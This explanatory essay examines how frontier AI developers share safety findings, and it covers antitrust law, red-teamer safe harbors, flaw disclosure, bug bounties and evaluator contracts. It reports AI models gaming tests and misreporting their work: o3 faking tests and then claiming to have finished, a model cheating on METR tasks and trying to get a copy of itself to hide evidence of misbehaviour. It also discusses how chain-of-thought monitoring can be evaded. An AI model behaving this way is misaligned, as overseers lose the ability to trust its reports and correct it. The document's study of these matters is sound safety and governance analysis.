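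Members also agreed to limit how they use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all connected with safety or security. Suppose OpenAI told the other members that their models might answer harmful questions phrased in the past tense. Google could add such questions to its tests and generate training examples that teach its model to refuse them, but it could not use the information to improve its model's programming ability. This rule is more precise than the informal exception for safety testing that Anthropic and OpenAI relied on in August 2025, because it restricts the purposes a finding can be used for without defining what counts as an evaluation.

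It is unclear how anyone would enforce such a limit, since outsiders cannot see how a company uses a warning. A writer in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders do not know whether or how the Forum will enforce it. The exchanges are also confidential. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members shared collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and safety protocols in the first year. The Forum says this led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it has not described any in enough detail for an outsider to check.

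Only Forum members receive the information. SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither is any start-up, although a jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on theirs. In February 2026 the Forum announced plans to try sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. It also wants to explore sharing with governments, on the condition that taking part does not trigger a legal duty to report. It argues that companies will say less if a confidential warning can become a regulatory filing, which is probably true. It would also suit the companies to be able to discuss their failures without telling a regulator. The Forum responds that serious incidents should go through a separate reporting system.

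Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were also using the Forum to share information that would help them detect distillation that broke their terms of service. According to The Star's longer version of the story, *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Companies have good reason to pool this information, because a distiller can spread its accounts over several developers so that each sees only a fraction of the traffic. Useful things to share include the accounts' network addresses, patterns in their behaviour and "hashed" prompts, which are digital fingerprints that let two companies check whether they received the same prompt without showing each other the text.

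Distillation fits the Forum's "threats" category if it counts as unauthorised access, but the companies also have a financial interest in stopping it. A source told Bloomberg that US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars in profit a year. Distillation is therefore a hard case for a channel that exists for safety, because sharing account data protects both the public from unsafe copies and the members from cheaper competitors.

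### Keeping models' reasoning readable

Some researchers want developers to protect chain-of-thought monitoring, a safety method that all of them could lose. A reasoning model usually writes its chain of thought in ordinary language, so a person or a second program can read it and may catch the model planning to deceive. A model is "monitorable" to the extent that this works, and OpenAI's tests showed that some models are more monitorable than others. When o3 intended to lie, it typically said so in its reasoning. In one run it recognised that a programming task was impossible, planned to write tests that its program would pass anyway, and then claimed to have finished. Opus 4's intentions were harder to detect because it tended to avoid words associated with lying. In one case it wrote of "carefully" crafting an explanation that would not directly admit what it had done.

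Shortly before the two reports appeared, researchers from several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published a joint paper on the subject. According to OpenAI's summary, the paper concludes that reading chains of thought is an effective but fragile way to understand scheming. The method is fragile because it depends on how developers train their models. For example, if a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to omit them but still act on them.

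A joint paper shows that researchers at rival companies agree about a danger, but it does not bind their employers. A commitment between the companies would be harder to keep than an agreement to share jailbreaks. Each company would have to give up training methods that made its models cheaper or more capable but made their reasoning less readable, and each would need some way to check that the others had done the same. The 2025 exercise would not have provided that check, because Anthropic had to leave out any test that needed the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, although OpenAI could print passages of Claude's reasoning in its report. Such a commitment would also raise issues under competition law, because competitors would be agreeing on how to design their products.

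### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves, whatever the intentions behind them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Testing a rival's released model restrains trade very little, because both companies remain free to sell what they like. But if the companies agree to postpone their next models, customers get less than they would have had, and a court may consider them a cartel.

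Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, an analysis by lawyers from October 2026, concludes that companies can most easily defend exchanging specific technical information about threats, vulnerabilities, malicious users, incidents and defences. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, said much the same about cybersecurity in 2014. Discussing prices, costs, customers or strategy is legally dangerous in any industry. For AI developers, the analysis adds model capabilities, release dates, spending on training, technical standards and the pace of development to that list.

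By this standard, the 2025 exercise was fairly safe, and most of the Forum's work is too. Sharing information about the Forum's "capabilities of concern" is riskier, because a developer that warns its rivals about an unreleased model's hacking ability also tells them something about its next product. The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law, and the restriction to safety uses presumably helps.

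Cooperation on safety can go wrong, as a case from the car industry shows. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* describes how European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. AI developers that adopted a common safety standard would run a similar risk if they also agreed not to exceed it.

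### Is antitrust a real obstacle or an excuse?

The dispute became public in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for deliberately slowing AI development and said the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as asking Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

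The best evidence of a real obstacle comes from the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, who testified to Congress in June 2026. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes him as saying that members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". This fits Bloomberg's April report, which concerned only detection. In his written statement, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share. The companies have strong commercial reasons to fight distillation together, so their caution makes it hard to believe that antitrust is just a pretext.

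Just Security's contributors explain why lawyers are cautious. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but an answer often takes months, and a researcher who finds a dangerous jailbreak can't wait that long. Small companies have less money for lawyers and no access to the Forum's channel. The contributors are not neutral, since their institute advised on a bill, introduced in July 2026, that would protect cooperation against serious AI risks, including joint delays. To use this protection, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those risks, and it would have to notify the Department of Justice before joining a delay. The contributors also concede that competition and personal rivalries may keep the companies from cooperating.

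Others think the companies already have the freedom they need. Lehane said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to talk about safety. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September, offered a meeting to any lab with a concern. A lawyer in private practice also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller), that companies have more room than the debate suggests. Some critics also suspect the companies' motives. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that asking for regulation and an exemption together "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

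People disagree partly because they have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Antitrust is a weak reason not to test a rival's released model or warn the rival about a jailbreak. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and the Forum's members signed their agreement, after the agencies had withdrawn the guidelines. The law may make such work slower and more expensive, but it has not prevented it.

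Antitrust law is a real obstacle when companies want to agree on when to release models or how fast to develop them. *AI Pacing Agreements* (October 2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a restriction of output or innovation, and that existing legal protections cover it only in part. Friendly remarks from officials do not remove the risk, because private parties and states can also bring antitrust claims. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading developers to slow AI's progress.

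The legality of a joint delay may depend heavily on how companies structure it. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told Clubic that the labs had put themselves in a difficult position by asking to slow down, since antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. They could have proposed to develop safety procedures together, with later releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has argued that the law already protects agreements to prevent a catastrophe as "ancillary restraints", restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs in order to work. On his view, two developers could probably agree to hold back their models until they had finished testing them together, but an agreement simply to wait six months would be harder to defend. The Justice Department was considering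 new guidance in September, but in mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough.

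## What protects red-teamers who work without a contract, and what do they owe?

OpenAI and Anthropic could relax their safety filters for each other in 2025 because they had an agreement. Red-teamers without a contract have only the terms of service, which often forbid the tests that would reveal a fault. Many software companies promise not to sue hackers who find and properly report a security hole, such as a way into another customer's account. But a chatbot can give dangerous advice without having a security hole, so these promises usually don't cover the person who shows that it does.

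### The 2024 proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked developers to extend the same protection to people who test models. It compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Cohere and the image company Midjourney. Most of the seven forbade jailbreaks and other ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing" if the tester reported the results immediately. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason when they blocked a request, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had a visible way to appeal.

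The group knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but it withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. It described only the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, who was investigating whether Midjourney reproduces copyrighted images. Midjourney banned him repeatedly and kept his subscription fees. It also added a warning to its terms that users who try to infringe intellectual property may face legal action or a permanent ban. Southen opened new accounts and finished the project.

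None of the examples in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* is a lawsuit against an independent red-teamer. The closest is OpenAI's suggestion, in its defense against a copyright claim, that the New York Times had hacked ChatGPT. Much of the other evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, who admit that the sample leaves out anyone too worried to start such work. Researchers in the sample chose milder topics than the ones they thought important, delayed publication, or showed their results only to friends. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Longpre added that less prominent researchers fear losing the chance to work at the companies they test.

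Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments by developers. In a legal safe harbor, the developer promises not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research under its disclosure rules, and it waives any terms of service that would forbid the work. If someone else sues the researcher, the developer will make it known that the research was in good faith. In a technical safe harbor, the developer promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise the researcher's account, to offer an appeal, and to restore any account it suspends by mistake. Researchers need both, because a developer that has promised not to sue can still stop their work by suspending their accounts.

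The group thinks the most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves at the time. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", though the group thought the scope was still ambiguous. Even after that change, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* concluded that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection.

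### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise in 2026

Anthropic's promise not to sue researchers still covers only conventional security. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, rules out legal action against people who look for technical weaknesses in its websites and applications, but excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". The May 2026 rules of its security bounty also exclude jailbreaks and harmful answers. Anthropic invites people to email it about such problems, probably sincerely, but it does not promise to leave their accounts open or not to sue them over how they found the problem. Even for security research, the promise applies only if Anthropic judges, "in our sole determination", that the researcher acted in good faith.

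OpenAI's position is less clear. Its disclosure policy, updated in November 2025, has no safe harbor clause, but it refers readers to the company's bounty rules for details, so the omission does not show that OpenAI has withdrawn its 2024 promise. In a separate policy on how it assigns entries in the public catalogue of software flaws, OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and other safety failures and asks people to report them through "dedicated channels".

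The clearest change since 2024 is that both companies now run standing programmes that pay researchers who report certain faults in how their models behave. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other companies, also published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor that any company can adopt and researchers can point to. According to MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*, HackerOne argued that AI testers often need techniques, and look for outcomes, that ordinary disclosure rules do not mention. It is unclear whether any frontier developer has adopted the text. The field for it in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty rules was blank in May 2026.

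Neither company's disclosure policy contains anything like the technical safe harbor. This is the bigger gap for red-teamers, because some have had their accounts suspended but there are no reported lawsuits against them.

### Legal risks in the United States

A developer that sues a tester for breaking its terms of service would normally have to show what the breach cost it. That is difficult if the tester only collected bad answers.

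The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, passed in 1986, is more threatening because it carries criminal as well as civil penalties. It forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they have. A developer could argue that a customer who uses a model in a forbidden way has exceeded their access, although Longpre and colleagues note that the law is complicated when the "attack" consists of questions to a model. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that this had made security researchers comfortable doing their testing. But the department was writing about security flaws, and a biased or dangerous answer may not count as one. HackerOne has asked it to explain how the policy applies to AI. The policy also applies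 only to prosecutors, so a developer can still bring a civil claim unless it has promised not to. For this reason, the wording proposed by Longpre and colleagues has the company declare such research "authorized" under the Act.

Researchers also worried about Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress had measures such as DVD encryption in mind. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the US Copyright Office, decides on exemptions, and security researchers already have one. In the 2024 round, academics and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, asked for another to cover "trustworthiness" research on generative AI, including tests for biased, sexually explicit or infringing output. Opponents included trade groups for DVD and Blu-ray copy protection, which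 feared that a loosely worded exemption would help pirates.

The U.S. Copyright Office recommended refusing the proposed exemption for AI security research, and the Librarian of Congress accepted its advice in full on 25 October 2024. The Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) gives as the main reason that the ban on bypassing access controls does not appear to cover this research at all. A login page is a real access control, but someone who enters valid details has not bypassed it, even if the terms forbid that person to have an account. Most district courts that have considered the point agree. A cap on the number of questions does not control access to a copyrighted work in the sense the law requires. Neither does a safety filter, since a nearly infinite variety of ordinary prompts will pass through it, and the system seems to process a jailbreak prompt like any other. IPWatchdog's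 *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the decision was not a judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

The Office also found that the real obstacle is the developer's control of its own platform, citing Longpre and colleagues' own remark that legal safe harbors do not stop companies from suspending accounts. It saw no example of a project abandoned because of Section 1201, and it noted that Southen had managed to finish his.

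The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Office must consult, agreed with most of this legal analysis but supported an exemption. It thought a researcher may well be bypassing a technical measure by using a jailbreak to obtain hidden instructions that a developer has trained its model not to reveal. It also gave more weight than the Office did to academics who said the law deterred them.

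Although the Office refused the exemption, it gave researchers an official opinion that most of their work falls outside the ban. It added that if a copyright claim did arise, the usual tests for fair use would favour them. It also worried that an exemption might do harm by implying that any testing its wording didn't cover was illegal. But the Office based its opinion of their work on what it called a thin record, and a court could disagree. Researchers can ask for an exemption again in the next round, due in 2027.

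Companies cannot waive every legal risk that testers face. In some places, generating certain images is a crime whatever the tester's purpose, and only the state can protect testers who do so.

### What the red-teamer owes in return

A red-teamer earns these protections by following rules, most of which come from software security. The Justice Department's definition of good faith requires researchers to access a system solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, to take care not to harm anyone, and to use the results mainly to improve security or safety. Longpre and colleagues apply the same definition to any behaviour that a developer's usage policy forbids. Threats are incompatible with good faith. Anthropic withholds its safe harbor from anyone who demands payment as a condition of revealing a flaw, and OpenAI did the same in its 2024 bounty rules for "extortion, threats, or other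 tactics". Red-teamers may accept a bounty the company has offered.

Testers must also leave other people's data alone. Anthropic asks researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. Under the 2024 proposal, someone who comes across private information has to stop, report it at once and delete every copy. This rule works well when the data is incidental, but it is awkward for research like Carlini's, which tests whether a model will reveal personal details from its training data, because those details are the evidence. A careful researcher could confirm a few records and report only a count of the rest, but would still have looked at private information.

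Next, the researcher tells the developer promptly and privately, and keeps the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. In its security rules, Anthropic asks researchers to tell nobody else about a flaw until it has confirmed in writing that they may. The company says it fully supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but its rules set no date after which they may publish without that confirmation.

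OpenAI keeps more freedom to disclose flaws in other companies' software than it gives outside researchers who find flaws in its own. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, OpenAI may go public if, for example, a supplier is unlikely to act or has not been diligent after receiving notice. An independent researcher could fairly ask OpenAI for the same right.

When publishing, the researcher should still leave out whatever would mainly help someone cause harm. Several papers the Copyright Office reviewed did this by printing only a few examples, shortening the harmful answers and adding a warning. Failure rates are nearly always safe to publish, but a working recipe for a poison isn't, even if the model no longer provides it.

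### How one flaw in four models would be reported

These rules are written for one researcher and one company, but a flaw in one model is often present in others. A researcher may report it to a single developer and leave the rest exposed, or may be so unsure of the rules that they tell no one. In March 2025, 34 authors affiliated with 24 organisations, including Google and Microsoft, proposed a common system for reporting flaws. Longpre and Appel summarise the proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

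The researcher would fill in a standard form that identifies the system, describes the flaw, explains how to reproduce it and names the policy it violates. The form would then go to a Disclosure Coordination Center, a new body that would pass it to everyone affected and set the publication date. Developers would accept anonymous reports and promise not to sue researchers without evidence that they had broken the developers' rules. Under Anthropic's current wording, the company need only decide that it doubts the researcher's good faith.

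Suppose a university chemist finds that a certain kind of question leads models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI to give dangerous details about a toxic compound. She asks each model 40 such questions, and one of them answers 12. That is a failure rate of 30 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The proposal calls for such figures because a developer that tries three questions and gets three refusals might otherwise conclude there is no problem.

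The timetable below shows how the case might proceed if the Center existed. The 90 days follow the usual practice in software security, and the other dates are invented.

| Day | What happens | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The chemist stops testing once she can prove the flaw, and sends the Center one report covering all four models | Nobody |
| 1 | The Center sends the report to all four developers at the same time | Nobody |
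| 10 | The developers have reproduced the flaw, and the Center warns companies that build products on the models and, because the subject is a poison, a government agency | Nobody |
| 40 | Three developers have fixed their models | They may install the fix but not describe the flaw |
| 80 | The fourth developer asks for 30 more days, and the Center decides | Nobody |
| 90, or 120 if the Center agrees | The agreed period ends | The chemist and all four developers, without the dangerous details |

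The developers need to hear at the same time. Otherwise, the first to know could fix its own model and announce the fix, and attackers would learn from the announcement what to try on the other three. That developer would also gain a commercial advantage from a report that the chemist made for everyone's safety. For the same reason, the three developers that finish their fixes early have to keep quiet about the flaw for a while.

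The hardest decision is whether to give the fourth developer more time. That developer should not make the decision, because it could keep the chemist and three competitors silent by being slow. But refusing the extension would expose its users to a known danger. One reasonable compromise is a single extension of fixed length, after which the chemist may publish her failure rates and a general description even if the fourth model is still faulty. Her readers would then learn which company had failed to act, but not how to exploit the flaw. The Center would have no legal power over any of the parties and would depend on the developers' cooperation.

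Without a Center, the chemist has to do all this herself. She would be wise to send four reports on the same day, each naming the other recipients and her intended publication date. Anthropic asks researchers to report a shared security flaw separately to each affected company, and says it will "never attempt to restrict" a researcher from reporting similar flaws elsewhere. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* also argues that developers need a process for disclosing significant risks to one another. The Frontier Model Forum could pass her warning to every developer except SpaceXAI, but its agreement does not include independent researchers like her.

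### Bug bounties and their secrecy terms

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay people who report flaws. Developers first offered bounties for ordinary security flaws. OpenAI's first programme rewarded 409 of these between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Developers were slower to pay for reports of bad behaviour by models. In 2024 OpenAI told researchers that model safety issues were a poor fit for a bounty because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This is a fair point, since a company can close a hole in its login page in an afternoon, but a model's tendency to agree with deluded users may take months of research to correct.

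OpenAI (2026) nevertheless launched a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for problems that are discrete enough to fix. It covers cases where an outsider takes control of a user's AI agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers ways of evading an account ban, which some banned researchers have needed to do. General jailbreaks remain out of scope, except in occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological weapons.

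Anthropic pays only for the most serious jailbreaks. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, a single method that works on a wide range of forbidden questions, if it extracts detailed and harmful biological information. Anthropic gives the people it accepts free access to a model set up for the purpose and permission to do what would get an ordinary customer suspended. This gives these participants some of the protection of a technical safe harbor.

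In exchange they sign an NDA, as contracted evaluators do. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but very little else. They may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it, though Anthropic may publish anything they submit.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A method that defeats Anthropic's filters could help someone make a weapon, and it may work on other companies' models long after Anthropic has blocked it. Publishing the test questions would make them useless as a test. But the NDA also covers facts that would endanger nobody, such as how many universal jailbreaks participants found in a year or how long each took to fix. An outsider would want those figures to judge whether the filters work.

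The NDA could also interfere with warnings to other developers. If the chemist had been investigating a biological agent and had joined Anthropic's programme, she could not safely tell Google about the same flaw in its model without first asking Anthropic. In its rules for security research, Anthropic promises never to restrict such reports, but the published summary of the NDA contains no similar exception. Anthropic would very likely agree, since it wants rivals to hear about shared risks. Still, she would be asking one competitor for permission to protect another's customers, so she would do better to settle the point before signing.

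A bounty may therefore be a bad choice for a researcher who wants to publish. It suits people who want the money or who have found something they consider too dangerous to publish.

### Would a safe harbor protect people with bad intentions?

Developers can object that someone trying to get instructions for a weapon sends the same questions as someone checking whether the model will refuse, and that anyone whose account is suspended can claim to have been doing research. If developers have to hesitate before acting on suspicious traffic, real attackers gain time. Bounties raise this problem less because the company chooses the participants.

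Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor depends on what people do, which is judged afterwards. A person who never reported a flaw, or who kept other people's data, has broken the conditions and can still face a lawsuit, so malicious use is as illegal as before. This is a convincing defense of the promise not to sue, because the developer gives up only claims against people who followed its rules, and it has little reason to bring those. It is a weaker defense of the promise not to suspend accounts, because a judgement made afterwards comes too late if the user already has the dangerous information. Someone could also report a flaw and keep a copy of what it produced.

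To protect accounts from suspension, the group suggests that researchers register in advance by telling the developer who they are, which account they will use, what forbidden subjects they plan to test and for how long. When the monitoring system flags an account, the company would check the register. It could suspend an unregistered account as usual. If the account is registered and the questions match the plan, the company would leave it open, or contact the researcher's institution if it is still worried. An appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, might take 30 days. Another version would let universities and nonprofits approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they grant. Meta has already shared social media data with academics through the University of Michigan in a similar way.

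Registration would probably deal with most of the risk, since few criminals will give their real name and employer to the company they mean to deceive. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, a developer could reasonably require something stricter, like the separate access Anthropic gives its bounty hunters. Longpre and colleagues accept that the balance between wider testing and misuse needs more empirical study, and nobody seems to have run a trial that would settle it.

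One of the group's criteria for keeping a flagged account open is that its owner belongs to a recognised research organisation, which would disadvantage people without an institution. That would bring back some of the favouritism the proposal was meant to end. An artist working alone, as Southen was, might find nobody to vouch for him.

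## What do contracted evaluators sign, and who decides what is published?

A contracted evaluator gives up some of the freedom an uninvited red-teamer has. In return, it may see a model before release, read the model's private reasoning and question the people who trained it. Developers usually keep these contracts secret, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces passages from the company's agreements with outside testers. METR has also described some of Anthropic's terms in appendices to its reviews.

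### The clauses of an evaluation agreement

The parties first have to agree on what the evaluator will examine. OpenAI commissions three kinds of work. In an independent evaluation, the outside team uses its own methods to answer a question such as how well a model can hack. In a methodology review, it checks the developer's tests instead of running its own. OpenAI wanted to know whether a criminal could retrain gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it published, for dangerous uses. It chose a review because few outsiders have the computing equipment for that experiment. The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which suggestions it had rejected and why. In the third kind, specialists try tasks from their own field with the model and score how much it helped.

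Scope determines what readers can conclude from a result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state whether a test measures a model's ability, the strength of a safeguard, or the difference between two models, and to report the budget. In one set of hacking tests, the UK AI Security Institute found that letting models write ten times as much text improved their performance by up to 59 per cent, so a failure on the smaller budget would have been weak evidence of what a patient attacker could do. The playbook is about the quality of evidence and doesn't discuss NDAs or the approval of drafts.

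Scope also covers which systems a test may interact with. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models acted on the public internet during tests by two outside evaluators. OpenAI (2026) then said it would review how it and its testers agree on scope, conditions for stopping a test, and incident notification.

The access clause covers what the developer hands over. By default, OpenAI provides models it intends to release. If it thinks a safety question requires more, it may supply the model's raw chain of thought or a "helpful-only" version, which answers harmful requests as readily as harmless ones. It sometimes agrees not to retain the evaluator's data, which helps the evaluator keep its test questions secret. The passages OpenAI published don't commit it to a particular kind of access or number of days, though the full contracts may.

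In one version of the confidentiality clause, OpenAI's confidential information includes the terms of the agreement, the evaluator's own work product, and anything the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business or technology. Scores that the evaluator's staff produced with their own tests are therefore confidential. The clause exempts information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it rightfully got from someone else.

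Under the same contract, a model's output is confidential if OpenAI has not released that model by the evaluator's proposed publication date, and this applies to "versions and snapshots" too. Suppose an evaluator tests an early snapshot in June and finds that it lies to its supervisor. OpenAI corrects the fault and releases the model in August. The June results would still be confidential under this definition because OpenAI never released that snapshot, though any results on the August model would not be. The evaluator would need permission to tell the public that the fault had existed.

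Another passage uses different terms for the parties and seems to come from a different template. There, the duty of confidence ends two years after OpenAI disclosed the information, but the evaluator must protect trade secrets for as long as they remain so. Researchers may publish non-commercial work on the public version of a model without OpenAI's approval. They may disclose information when a law or court order requires it, but they must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. What an evaluator can disclose or publish may therefore depend on which template it signed.

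Under the first template, the evaluator needs OpenAI's written approval for everything it wants to publish. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published wording doesn't limit it to those grounds or set a deadline for a reply. If they disagreed about whether a finding was accurate, the evaluator would have to accept OpenAI's position or leave the finding unpublished.

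A right to approve is much stronger than a right to redact, because it lets the developer stop the whole report. With only a right to redact, the developer can remove the technical detail behind a finding, but the finding still appears, and readers may be able to see that something is missing.

OpenAI published no passage about what happens if either side withdraws. In practice, a developer can cut off the evaluator's access to the model, and an evaluator can stop work. Neither step is likely to end the evaluator's duty of confidentiality, because it still has the information it received. An evaluator that resigned in protest might therefore be unable to explain why. Evaluators would do well to ask in advance for the right to say that they started the work, that it stopped, and who stopped it.

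### How METR's terms changed

METR has worked under several such arrangements, and it has been unusually open about them.

| Published | Subject | What METR received in confidence | Who could stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 and Claude | Early versions of the models | The developers |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Raw reasoning and answers to a checklist | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 | The unredacted report and answers to questions | Anthropic reviewed the text; the extent of its rights is unclear |
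| May 2026 | Anthropic's report on automated research | Internal evidence and survey questions | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | Risks inside four developers | Internal models and information about their use | Nobody, but each company approved the use of its own secrets |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Raw reasoning, a model without the usual safeguards, and reports of internal incidents | OpenAI, for conclusions that relied on secrets |

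In the 2023 work, METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never saw the version that OpenAI released. Everything was under NDA. METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect the decision to release. Some people still said METR had audited the models. METR asked them not to, and called the work an informal pilot or a research collaboration.

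By August 2025 METR could publish a full report on GPT-5, with OpenAI's approval. Lucas Sato of METR later listed some of what was missing from it after OpenAI's review, including details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background to an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI on 1 August. He wrote that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

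The terms were similar for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR wrote at the top of its report that OpenAI's "comms and legal team required review and approval of this post". METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and would not judge the conclusions. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review and could publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

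The report that OpenAI approved was not especially flattering. METR tried to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 if it counted cheating as success. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested in the same set-up. It also reported that in incidents inside OpenAI, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If OpenAI had wanted to use its veto to protect its reputation, it would have had reason to block these findings. Still, either side can abandon an informal understanding, and it's odd for a communications team to take part in a review meant to look only for trade secrets.

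### Anthropic's redactions and its veto

In 2025, Anthropic instead gave METR both the full text of its report on sabotage risk and the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the difference. The report covered the risk that a model acting on its own might contribute to a later catastrophe.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) asks how much Anthropic redacted and of what kind, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any missing passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions small and justified. They covered matters such as how Anthropic filters its training data, which could help a competitor. METR asked Anthropic to summarise some missing evidence about how much more computation had gone into training Opus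 4 than earlier models. Anthropic then added that it had given METR an estimate, but did not publish the figure.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of its report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic said it removed four of them to protect intellectual property. METR replied that one of those four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It also thought Anthropic should have cited operational security as well as public safety when explaining the fifth, and could have published part of one passage with little downside. METR was free to make these small objections, which a reader with only the public version could not have made.

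METR's tests cover only what a developer has visibly removed from a document. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions about Opus 4.6 in private, and METR did not consider whether each answer should have been public. The problem was greater in the spring of 2026, when METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on specific redactions, but its argument relied heavily on internal evidence. A developer could satisfy all four tests by leaving sensitive evidence out of the document from the start.

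Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, according to the review itself. METR published it in May 2026 without redactions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The most reassuring option was "Unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50 per cent. Anthropic had also counted one person who never directly answered as saying no, a mistake it planned to correct. METR wrote a second review that took the expected changes into account, but it published both and advised people to read the original.

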